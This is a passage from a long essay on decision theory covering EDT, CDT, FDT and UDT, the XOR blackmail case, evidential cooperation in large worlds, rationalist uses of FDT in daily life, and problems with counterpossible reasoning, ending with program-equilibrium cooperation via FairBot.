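Yudkowsky and Soares look for cases in which self-knowledge would not help. They begin with an agent choosing between $1 and $100. If she is certain that she will take the $1, EDT cannot evaluate taking the $100, because a probability conditional on a zero-probability event is undefined. Defenders of EDT reply that no one should be so certain, because a cosmic ray could strike her brain and make her take the $100.

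Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, so EDT recommends the $1. Her belief is also correct, because she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, and each time she ends up $900 poorer. Causal and functional agents ignore this correlation and take the $100.

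An evidential theorist can fairly ask where the agent got her belief. The evidence of a ray strike outweighs the extra $99 only if taking the $100 raises the probability of a strike by more than 9.9 percentage points. If rays strike one person in a million, she must initially think she has less than about nine chances in a million of deciding on the $100. An agent who starts with a higher probability takes the $100, and her expectation that she will do so is just as self-confirming. The case therefore shows that EDT can trap an agent who starts with a strange belief about herself, not that it leads ordinary agents to turn down $100. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice should get her out of the trap.

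### XOR blackmail

Their other case does not depend on a strange starting belief. It comes from Soares and Fallenstein, and its name refers to the logical operation "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter, which demands $1,000. He sends it if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

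- she has no termites and will pay
- she has termites and will not pay

The letter explains this rule. There are four possibilities.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **She would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

When the letter arrives, she can be certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. Under EDT, she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose an average of $10,990, and people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. The $990 difference is the average payment to the predictor, who can collect $1,000 from any evidential agent whose house has no termites.

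CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, for different reasons. The causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If she has them and someone asks what would have happened if she had paid, she says that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The functional agent says that she would not have received the letter. She refuses because her output affects which letters arrive but leaves the chance of termites at 1%.

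The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even if she knows everything about herself. Richard Jeffrey's ratification rule doesn't help either. It says that an agent should choose only an act they would still prefer once they were sure of choosing it, and she still prefers to pay when she is sure she will. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only way to stop her is to convince her in advance that she will certainly refuse, so that she cannot evaluate paying at all. They add, following Joyce, that EDT can hardly be the correct theory if somebody else has to work out the best act first and then indoctrinate her.

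An evidential theorist can point out that among people who hold the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A functional theorist has to include people who never received a letter in the average to argue that refusers do better, as she does when she defends refusing to pay a blackmailer. The evidential argument is consistent, but few people find it convincing when the payment so plainly buys nothing. Carlsmith, who leans slightly towards EDT over CDT, regards this as the most damaging case against EDT.

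Carlsmith's own variant shows that EDT's mistake in the original case is not simply that it tries to manage news about the past. Once a year, the predictor sends everyone a letter demanding $1,000, having already given termites to only those she predicted would refuse. As in the original case, the house either has termites or doesn't by the time the letter comes. But now evidential agents pay $1,000 a year and stay free of termites, while causal agents refuse and get termites every year. Carlsmith finds paying much more reasonable here, and FDT's formula agrees with EDT because the agent's output affects the termites themselves.

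The evidential theorist can correct the mistake by evaluating policies from the beliefs she held before the letter came. Learning that she has a policy of refusing gives her no evidence about termites, and the policy saves her $990 on average. EDT then agrees with FDT in both cases without mentioning functions. However, she must sometimes set aside what she has since learned, and decide how much of it to set aside. Updateless theories already face these difficulties.

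### Cooperation across a large universe

If weak correlations matter, large numbers of weakly correlated agents could matter a great deal. Oesterheld develops this idea in his 2017 paper, starting with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply with C or D, without communicating. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all choose C and $5 if all choose D, but whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should choose C, and he called this superrationality.

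For an evidential theorist, the match does not have to be close. If a player's choosing C raises the probability that each of the other 19 chooses it by r, she expects to gain 19 × $2 × r and gives up $5, so C is the better choice if r is above about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 other players, r would only have to be above 0.25 percentage points.

Oesterheld doubts that this matters much on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. He illustrates this with a postal worker who reads the replies and tells each player, reliably, that 18 of the other 19 will choose D. Her own choice then tells her almost nothing about theirs, and the reason to cooperate disappears. Distant parts of the universe are different, because nobody can send us such reports. His argument then runs as follows:

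1. The universe, or a multiverse, is probably so large that it contains a vast number of agents we can never affect or observe.
2. Some of them reason about problems like this one as we do, but have different values.
3. Some of them care about what happens in our part of the universe, as we may care about what happens in theirs.
4. Each of us can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to our own.
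5. If we do so, that is evidence that they do too, and everyone's values gain.

In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little of it left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. One of those agents may care only about art and live in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each should help the other.

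Oesterheld concludes that such an agent should act on a weighted sum of the values of everyone who cooperates in this way, without favouring her own. In a simplified model, the agents' choices match perfectly, and each can produce either b units for her own values or c units for those of one cooperator picked at random. Each gets b if all serve their own values and can expect c if all help others, so she should help others whenever c is larger than b. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her, so she does not need to find agents who can repay her. In practice, Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our more capable descendants, including advanced AI systems, reason well about such cooperation.

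The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld thinks the argument works under most non-causal theories, including FDT, although the name suggests EDT. It does not work under CDT. A causal agent might bind herself to cooperate with copies made of her later, but doing so has no effect on agents who already exist beyond her reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the 2017 paper, lists later research up to 2025 in its *Overview* but says that ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

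Some critics suspect that the argument lets a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominate everything else. Oesterheld replies that the probabilities are small only for each individual agent. If one agent's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion others is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect about ten million more cooperators, and the actual number will be close to that if their decisions are otherwise mostly independent. He also grants that a few agents might be less likely to cooperate if she does, but such negative correlations cannot be strong across a large group, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match.

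DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a harder problem. He argues that agents' decisions may correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who do not. Suppose that half of all distant agents share our values and half hold a different set. Each can produce 1 unit for their own values or 3 units for the other side's. If we help the other side, the probability that each agent who shares our values does the same rises by s, and our values lose 1 unit whenever one does. The probability that each agent on the other side helps us rises by d, and our values gain 3 units whenever one does. With very many agents on both sides, helping is worthwhile only if 3d is greater than s. A larger universe does not change this, because it multiplies the losses and the gains equally.

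Oesterheld had considered the related worry that people correlate only with near-copies of themselves, who would mostly share their values anyway. He answered that agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. That gives some reason to think d is above zero, but the argument for cooperating needs d to be at least a certain fraction of s, and no one has a good way to measure either.

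## How rationalist communities took up the idea and widened it

The rationalist community, a network of people around MIRI and the forum LessWrong, took almost ten years to turn an intuition about Newcomb's problem into a published theory. In the meantime, looser versions of the idea spread as advice on dieting, keeping promises and standing up to threats. Rationalists who used functional decision theory in daily life seldom tried to measure how closely other people's choices matched their own.

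### From a blog post to a research programme

Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), which introduced the transparent boxes, argued for leaving the $1,000 behind. In a post of 31 January 2008, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued that rationality should be about winning, so anyone who envies the one-boxers their million should take one box too.

Yudkowsky had not yet published a theory to go with this. In July 2009 he posted a list of problems he could not solve with TDT. Dai published UDT on 13 August, and six days later Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His one-sentence version of the theory begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In February 2010 Drescher posted a problem for TDT. Yudkowsky's long manuscript, which the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) published, also dates from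 2010.

MIRI's interest in the subject came from AI. An AI that plans has to work out how good the world would be if it took each available action, and its designers need to know what that "if" should mean. Soares compared the whole problem of AI to finding a high-scoring action, given a function that scores actions. If the designers have the wrong account of what would follow from an action, even an AI that searches well will be using the wrong function.

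MIRI's researchers worried that AI designers who did not understand hypotheticals would be like people building a probabilistic reasoner without knowing probability theory. Such designers might succeed by trial and error, as evolution did, but they could not tell in advance which designs were promising or trace a failure to its cause. The researchers did not think that safety depended on programming an AI to follow FDT.

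They also could not count on an AI to correct the fault itself. In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky argued that causal and evidential agents able to rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. But a causal agent would have no reason under CDT to make this change for predictions already made, so it would become what Yudkowsky later called "Son-of-CDT" rather than a functional agent.

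Some AI researchers on LessWrong doubted that this work would help. They pointed out that UDT was no use for understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and they expected the first powerful AI systems to be as unlike MIRI's ideal reasoners as AlphaGo was. One reply was that older theories, including probability theory and game theory, had helped people build programs like it, so a better theory might help with later ones.

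Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2017 paper partly for philosophers. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, they drafted it before *Cheating Death in Damascus* and shortened it after several rounds of comments from philosophers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* came out of the material they cut. They left out some versions of the story as "needlessly cruel to CDT".

They hoped the name FDT would cover both TDT and UDT, and they asked Dai to be a co-author. According to the LessWrong wiki's page on TDT, Dai declined because he had meant UDT to be close in spirit to EDT, whereas the paper presented FDT as a change from physical to logical causation. People at MIRI have disagreed about what the name covers. The wiki page describes FDT as neutral on whether an agent should update on what she sees. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), thought the name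 originally meant theories like UDT and excluded TDT.

### From a theory to a rule of life

In 2011 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited TDT with helping him lose 100 pounds. He used to buy garlic knots on his way home from class. One day he asked himself whether he would give them up if he could enjoy, that same day, the full effect of never having eaten them. He would make the same choice on every similar day, so he treated that day's choice as settling all of them, and he never stopped there for a snack again. Critics of using TDT in everyday life ask where anyone would find another TDT agent, and Mowshowitz answered that a person's later self counts as one.

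A person's later self is probably the closest thing to a copy anyone will meet, but as in Yudkowsky and Soares's gym example, the argument works only if the two are alike in every relevant way. In his manuscript, Yudkowsky imagines people in a world full of chocolate-chip cookies who have evolved the ability to make resolutions that carry themselves out. Mowshowitz may have come close to having this ability. He partly credited his success to unusually strong willpower and acknowledged that diets like his almost never work. He had also lost the weight before he read about TDT, so the theory explained a method he had already used.

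*TDT for Humans*, part of a 30-day self-improvement course, turns his story into a general rule that people should treat each decision as a commitment to decide the same way in all similar situations. The post gives three reasons this is hard for real people. First, different drives are dominant at different times, so the drive behind a resolution to diet does not control what a person chooses when hungry. Second, people can escape a resolution by changing what they count as a similar situation. Third, each act changes the person who performs it.

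The post therefore suggests crediting each decision with only a tenth of the value of making it every time. In the gym example, going today would then be worth $100,000, still far more than the $1,000 from skipping it. The reasoning is that habits get easier. If the effort starts at 100 units and falls by 10 a day, the first ten days take 550 units in total (the post gives 500), and after that the habit takes no effort. A causal theorist can accept all of this, because today's act helps to cause the habit.

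One reader warned that the stronger rule can be "psychologically crushing". If missing the gym once shows that you are the kind of person who doesn't go, a single lapse can make you give up. But this is evidential reasoning, since it treats the lapse as bad news about yourself. "Be the kind of person who goes" can also be causal advice about forming habits. It is FDT advice only if something else, such as your later self or another person's prediction, depends on how you reason now.

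Promises that nobody can enforce often involve a prediction. In *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied (2026) proposed treating FDT as a theory of commitment. His version of Parfit's hitchhiker stands at the cash machine and wishes he could keep his $1,000. He finds he can't imagine leaving without paying, and supposes that "this is just the kind of guy I am". He then realises that this is why the driver rescued him.

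Most promises have lower stakes than the hitchhiker's and are made to worse judges of character. Suppose that borrowing $100 is worth $120 to someone, and that she has no legal, moral or reputational reason to repay it. Let s be the probability that the lender trusts her if she would repay, and t the probability if she would not. A policy of repaying is worth s × $20 on average, and a policy of keeping the money is worth t × $120. FDT therefore recommends repaying only if the lender is more than six times as likely to lend to someone who would repay. An old friend might be that good a judge, but a stranger probably isn't. FDT can recommend paying the hitchhiker's driver even if the driver is a much worse judge, because the ride is worth a thousand times its price. A maxim of keeping every promise follows from FDT only with the added assumption that other people can nearly always tell whether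 we would keep our word.

In *Random thoughts on game theory and what it means to be a good person*, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, applied the timeless approach to threats and punishment. He suspected that most of our ideas about being a good person are attempts to work out how to coordinate with others. But he was unsure whether you should hand your wallet to an armed robber, or to someone who can launch America's nuclear weapons. He was also unsure whether you should punish a friend who promised to drive you home and then got drunk, if the friend wouldn't remember any punishment you gave him that night. Habryka had some idea of an answer in each case, but every answer seemed to leave him open to exploitation. He found it fairly obvious what to do in a game with copies of oneself, but much less obvious once anyone else took part.

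One reader replied that he would hand a mugger his wallet. Muggings are rare enough that he does not prepare for them, and if they became common he would look for a better policy. FDT also recommends handing over the wallet unless the mugger can tell in advance who will resist, and the same exception applies to blackmail.

Mowshowitz extended the argument to governments. In *Ukraine #3* (Zvi, 2022), he asked why so many Americans supported a no-fly zone over Ukraine when it would mean NATO and Russia shooting at each other. He suggested that public anger works as a commitment device. An aggressor can push a cautious president a long way, but has to be more careful if voters might force the president to escalate, so demanding something foolish could be part of a sensible policy.

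Ordinary deterrence theory already explains the value of such commitments, so this argument hardly depends on FDT. It does depend on the aggressor foreseeing the reaction, and Mowshowitz conceded that a ruler used to escalating until others back down may not notice this kind of threat. Assumptions about who can predict whom matter even more in the most extreme uses of these ideas, such as the fear of a future AI known as Roko's basilisk and the Zizians' refusal to ever give in.

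The widest version of the rule treats one's choice as made for everyone who thinks the same way. The theory makes a narrower claim, which *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts as "You're all your copies at once." In an online discussion that touched on investing in the AI company Anthropic, one participant used "FDT" to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to everyone in one's "reference class", and placed Dai in the same class. Dai had turned down a chance to invest, but replied that FDT was not his reason. He had mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans or getting involved in work he thought increased the risk of catastrophe.

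Dai also suspected that the right class for a typical human decision is tiny, perhaps only copies of oneself in other possible universes. Two people who both worry about AI may still differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their opinions of other people, all of which affect what they decide. If he is right, one person's decision to vote, invest or keep a promise determines almost nobody else's decision.

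### Kant's universal law and rule consequentialism

Choosing as if for everyone who thinks alike resembles Immanuel Kant's best-known moral test, which asks us to act as if the maxim, or principle, behind our act were to become a universal law of nature. Kokotajlo (2022), in *Immanuel Kant and the Decision Theory App Store*, derives something similar, half in jest. If the optimal decision function defected against its twin, an otherwise identical function that cooperated with its twin would do better, so the first function would not be optimal. Kokotajlo concludes that, whatever our goals, the optimal function tells us to avoid doing what we wouldn't want other rational agents to do in similar situations.

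But "rational agents" here means agents who follow the optimal function, and perhaps few people do. One reader added that, in real life, he is not very good at telling which decision theory someone else is using. Past behaviour is a poor guide, because even a causal decision theorist will cooperate in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma, such as one the players expect to repeat.

FDT and Kant's test can recommend different choices in Hofstadter's 20-player game. Suppose a player is selfish, k of the other 19 share her decision function, and the rest choose independently. Choosing C then gains her $2k and costs her $5, so FDT recommends it only if at least three others share her function. Kant's test does not depend on k, and would presumably require her to choose C even if nobody else reasoned as she does.

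Kant's law also applies to people whatever their goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* (2010), human autonomy is the fundamental idea of his critical philosophy, and he thought that a rational being gives the moral law to itself. FDT, by contrast, starts from whatever the agent wants. Under FDT, two thieves who share a decision function should cooperate in robbing a bank. Kant forbids borrowing money on a false promise to repay it, even from a lender who is a very poor judge of character. Under FDT, a selfish borrower should keep such a lender's money.

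Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results for everyone. A reader of Schmied's essay thought the dispute over FDT was just the familiar conflict between rule consequentialism and theories that judge each act by its own results. Schmied disagreed, because functional theorists claim that the act that looks irrational at the time is correct. But rule consequentialists say much the same about right acts, so the comparison seems fair on this point.

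Rule consequentialism and functional decision theory differ over whose behaviour the agent should imagine changing. If hardly anyone paid ransoms, there would be few kidnappings, so a rule consequentialist might tell a family to refuse to pay even though most other families pay. An agent following functional decision theory asks what depends on her own reasoning. If kidnappers can't tell her apart from people who pay, a policy of refusing does nothing to protect her family, so she should pay.

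Under the popular rule, an agent imagines a large group all acting as she does, as in Kant's ethics and rule consequentialism. The rule also includes the claim that her choice settles what the whole group does. That claim is part of FDT but not of the moral theories, and FDT limits it to agents whose behaviour depends on her decision function. Someone who thinks people ought to act on principles they could want everyone to follow can still give the same advice, but as a moral view that needs its own defence.

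### Doubts within the community

Dai (2023), one of the more prominent doubters, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought MIRI had perhaps made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought reveals many new problems where there had seemed to be only one.

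Some of these problems concern values. A selfish person who is about to be duplicated may want both duplicates to do well, but afterwards each duplicate will look after itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't have such self-centred values, though people seem to. Other problems arise between agents, because each may gain by being the first to commit to a tough demand. It is unclear how to prevent a race to commit first when agents can reason about each other's commitments before they meet.

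Dai also describes a population made up mostly of TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. If 1% of the agents are causal and the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma, the functional agents cooperate and average $990,000, while the causal agents defect and average $991,000. The functional agents have no better option, since they would get $1,000 each if they all defected, but the causal agents still benefit from their cooperation without returning it.

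Dai's most practical worry is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out mathematically how its decisions relate to those of others. Humans can't do this, and he knows of no good account of what they should do instead. In his own life, he relies on standard game theory based on CDT and on common-sense ethics. Commenting on Schmied's essay, he wrote that he has "little idea what concrete recommendations" LessWrong-style decision theory makes.

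FDT is still the theory people most associate with the community. Schmied calls it the main LessWrong-style decision theory, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* calls it the rationalist theory "du jour". LessWrong readers defended FDT against that critique. These are individual impressions and don't show how many members accept or use the theory.

Technical work continues, much of it on UDT. LessWrong's *Decision theory* page lists Demski's *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025, and a new variant of counterfactual mugging, from March 2026. In March 2025, more than seven years after Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the page still had a note asking someone to add material on FDT. Forum members also make fun of the subject. On 1 April 2025 one of them posted *VDT*, a spoof paper that credits decision theory with "generating endless LessWrong comments since the beginning of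 time". It has a score of 355 on the forum, compared with 29 for *Geometric UDT*.

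## Does it make sense to suppose that one's decision function gives a different output?

An agent who follows functional decision theory weighs her options by imagining different outputs of her decision function, although a function has only one output for a given input. If hers returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. So she evaluates every option she rejects using a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent is impossible. A causal decision theorist who imagines her taking both boxes also supposes something false, but it is not impossible, because her hand could have moved differently without any change to mathematics.

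Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of what would be true if a decision function gave a different output. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares add that a full version of the theory will also need an account of when two algorithms are similar. They do not think either account is needed to analyze the classic problems.

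### Schwarz's worries about impossible suppositions

Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove something by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive an absurdity. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz pointed out in his referee report that, on this approach, the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could not compare her options, because each one she was going to reject would have every payoff at once.

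Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would still make sense when she supposes that her decision function gives a different output. She has to stay certain of basic arithmetic to calculate anything, but basic arithmetic implies that her function returns what it actually returns. She would then be certain of the axioms and also certain that something they imply is false, which breaks the rules of probability.

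This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's covers FDT as well as CDT. The theorem derives expected utility from more basic conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz replies that it assumes coherent probabilities. It also assumes that the agent performs an act in the situation she supposes when evaluating it. An FDT agent evaluates refusing a blackmailer by supposing that he probably never writes to her, in which case she has nothing to refuse.

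Schwarz's remaining worry is how much the supposition changes. Supposing that someone takes both boxes at noon concerns one event, but supposing that FDT returns "two boxes" for this problem concerns everyone who ever follows FDT in it. Schwarz asks whether FDT's outputs for other problems stay the same under that supposition. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because a different act would have good results in another.

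An agent's choice can depend on how much of her decision function she varies, as loops (2026) shows in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*. A thousand identical, deterministic agents cannot communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer, and if anyone does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million. If they all have the same observations, they all act alike, so nobody should volunteer. If each agent instead sees her own serial number, they can act differently. An agent who varies only her output for "number 7" would pay $1 and get nothing by volunteering, so she presumably stays out, like everyone else. An agent who varies her whole policy does best with a policy that has exactly one volunteer, which is worth about $999,000 on average. There are a thousand such policies, and the published theory has no rule for choosing among them.

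### "Technical rather than philosophical"

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. An agent following functional decision theory also needs to evaluate only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. People already do this to some extent when they notice that someone is predicting them and take it into account.

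The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent is still deliberating, because she does not yet know which supposition is impossible, like someone studying an unproved conjecture. The comparison works less well if she has solved the same problem before, or has read her own program and worked out what it will do. There is also a difference in how they reason from the supposition. A mathematician who supposes the conjecture false accepts whatever follows, but the agent has to let the predictor's forecast change while keeping arithmetic as it is, so she needs a rule for deciding what changes and what stays fixed.

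CDT has a related difficulty if agents are deterministic. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post that tries to turn the theory into a usable procedure, describes an agent who is simulated three times in identical circumstances. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press a button and loses $1 if exactly one does. The copies must all act alike, so she cannot lose the $1. Yet a causal agent who expects the other copies not to press will not press either, because she considers the impossible outcome in which she alone presses. (If she expects them to press, she has no reason not to.) The post acknowledges that FDT also considers impossible outcomes, but argues for FDT on the grounds that the ones it considers seem more reasonable. A causal theorist can reply that a glitch in one machine would be enough to make one copy act differently, whereas no glitch could change a function.

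### Two calculators and a minus sign

Even a complete theory of counterpossibles would leave open which objects in the world depend on the agent's function. MacAskill raised this problem with an example of two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that shows a minus sign in front of an answer only when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and no further fact about which algorithm either one is "really" running. If he is right, there may also be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

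The minus sign alone should not be much of a problem for FDT. The theory depends on what would change if the sum came out differently, and both displays would change, whichever description one prefers. The twin dilemma works the same way. If the twin's machine labels its buttons the other way round, the agent needs to know which button releases the money, not whether the two machines count as running the same algorithm.

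One pragmatic version of FDT builds on this. It compares two processes by whether some relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one's behaviour into the other's, without defining when two algorithms are the same. The two calculators easily meet this condition. The agent follows CDT's recommendation unless she finds a relabelling that is probably correct and that she can use to her advantage. She one-boxes against a predictor who simulates her but two-boxes against one who checks for a gene, since nobody has ever seen a gene change with a person's decision.

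The match must be one she can use. Without this requirement, enough freedom to relabel would let a brain match a cloud of dust. She can also test for a match by running a simulation on many inputs and seeing whether it keeps matching her, without imagining an impossible output on any of them. But matches on other inputs support a conclusion about this one only if the same thing explains the match in both cases. The author admits to relying on human judgement to recognise such facts, and calls this a sensitive point.

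MacAskill's general doubt is harder to answer. An agent's function may be rewritten or merged with other calculations inside a larger system, so that nobody would recognise it. No program can decide in every case whether two programs compute the same function. An agent who imagines changing her function's output would have to find every place it appears, or accept that the advice she gets depends on which ones she noticed.

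### Supposing that one had a different function

An agent could avoid the impossible supposition by asking "what if I were using a function that returns 'two boxes'?" instead of "what if this function returned 'two boxes'?" Other people do use such functions, so the new supposition isn't impossible. Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares had not chosen something like it.

They had considered this idea, in the form of an agent who goes through a list of other functions, asks how well she would do with each, and copies the best. They argue that this gains nothing in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses, which is the one that goes through the list. To get a full box, she must imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the one she is considering, which is the same impossible supposition.

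Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the change helps more than this. Kocurek favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. The paper distinguishes two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". The phrase can name the same function in every situation, or it can pick out whichever function the agent uses in the situation under discussion, much as "the president" picks out different people in different years. On the second reading, "her algorithm returns 'two boxes'" is an ordinary claim that happens to be false. If it were true, the predictor would have examined an agent with a different algorithm and would probably have left the box empty. Kocurek finds that this reading still gives one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion problem and staying in Damascus.

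The first reading matters only to an agent who is certain which function she uses and would remain certain whatever output it gave. Few people have that certainty, though Kocurek allows that someone might reach it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more likely case, and FDT was developed with such agents in mind.

Kocurek does not discuss the twin dilemma, where the second reading does less well than it does with predictors. If a predictor examined the agent, a different agent would have led to a different forecast. But if her twin is on the other side of the universe and the two came to reason alike independently, like the human and alien calculators, her twin would still have used the old function had she used a different one. On this reading, she then has no reason to cooperate. If a common designer built them both,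 she can imagine the designer having built both differently, but that reasoning depends on their shared history rather than their shared function. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one theory for both predictors and twins.

Mechanised causal graphs, which researchers applied to decision theories in 2023, formalise this approach. In these graphs, each ordinary variable has a second node for the rule that determines its value. CDT changes the node for the agent's act, while FDT changes the node for the rule that produces it. This makes the difference between the theories exact, and it doesn't require supposing anything mathematically impossible, because an agent can have one rule or another. But the method assumes prior knowledge of which other nodes the rule affects.

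### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek also has an answer for agents who do know their own function. Kocurek suggests that when someone supposes something impossible, we should treat them as reinterpreting some of the words in it. For example, a logician who rejects part of classical logic may be less than certain of "A or not A". A classical observer can still describe the logician's beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as the observer distinguishes the logician's "not" from the classical one. In the same way, an agent can imagine that "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is true under some other meaning of "+", and her probabilities are still coherent when described from outside. This answers Schwarz's objection about probability, but the agent still has to decide which new meaning to use.

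There are many candidates. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay, lists five ways to understand a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

- The claim is literally true. Subtracting 1048 from both sides then shows that 6288 is not equal to itself.
- Addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers.
- The plus sign stands for a different operation.
- "1048" names a different number.
- The two sides of the equation use different number bases.

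The same choice of interpretation arises when we suppose that FDT recommends two-boxing: FDT might have an exception for this problem alone, it might be a different theory throughout, or "FDT" might name something else. A predictor who had studied the theory in general could foresee a change throughout the theory but miss a single exception. Kocurek grants that people use only a small set of reasonable reinterpretations, and thinks that different applications may need different ones. Artificial agents might learn which of them lead to the most utility in typical cases. That could produce a successful agent, but we still wouldn't know what the supposition meant before training.

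*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests another solution. An agent who supposes that FDT recommends something it doesn't can prove anything, including 0 = 1, but she can't do so if she supposes what it actually recommends. So she could discard every option from which she can prove 0 = 1, and whatever remained would be FDT's advice. The essay presents this as a speculation that probably won't work. One reason to agree is that the test only identifies what a decision function returns, while an agent compares options to settle what it should return. Any theory would therefore pass the test. If a theory always takes both boxes, for example, two-boxing is the option that remains.

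### Working out what depends on what

*Operationalizing FDT* is the most detailed attempt to construct the graph that FDT's formula takes as given. It starts from Parfit's hitchhiker, who is already in town when she decides whether to pay. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so an agent cannot have observed it yet. But in FDT's graph, being in town is downstream of the output of the hitchhiker's algorithm, and she has already observed it. To conclude that refusing would have left her in the desert, she has to forget that she is in town before she works out the consequences. The post therefore defines the operation as forgetting every observation downstream of the output, then cutting the links that lead into the output, and then setting its value.

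The author is not sure whether to cut the links in cases like the following. Suppose that early in life someone finds a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: she will die soon, or she will set fire to $10. Burning the money does nothing to keep her alive. She keeps her $10 if she cuts the links, and burns it, as an evidential agent would, if she doesn't. The author also suggests that nobody could be in this position without some deeper link between the two events.

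The post uses a method from ordinary causal inference to find the arrows. If one event causes two others, the two are correlated, but the correlation disappears once we know about the first. Mathematical facts can follow the same pattern for someone who has not yet worked them out. Yudkowsky's observer expects the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune to match, but once she knows the product, she can learn nothing more about one display from the other. So she can infer a graph from the pattern in her uncertainty about logical facts.

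The pattern vanishes once she knows the facts. The post suggests that she could go back to an earlier state of belief, or compare proofs and count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share some structure. A reader objected that comparing proofs would detect only facts that support each other, since proving one thing never makes another harder to prove. The same correlations can also fit graphs whose arrows point in different directions. The author expects real graphs to be rich enough to settle the directions, but still starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it until the correlations fit. The post says a proper formalisation would remove the need for that initial guess.

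*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* proposes doing without these arrows. Two real agents would only approximate FDT, using similar but not identical algorithms. If each imagines changing her own algorithm's output while holding the other's fixed, both may defect. The post proposes that each agent instead consider the probability that the other cooperates, given that her own algorithm returns "cooperate". This handles imperfect copies well, but it brings FDT close to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a version and note that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

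### Cooperation by proof

The most exact results on cooperation through shared reasoning avoid impossible suppositions. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe from exploitation, but it will defect against a copy with one extra space. They designed a more tolerant program, FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

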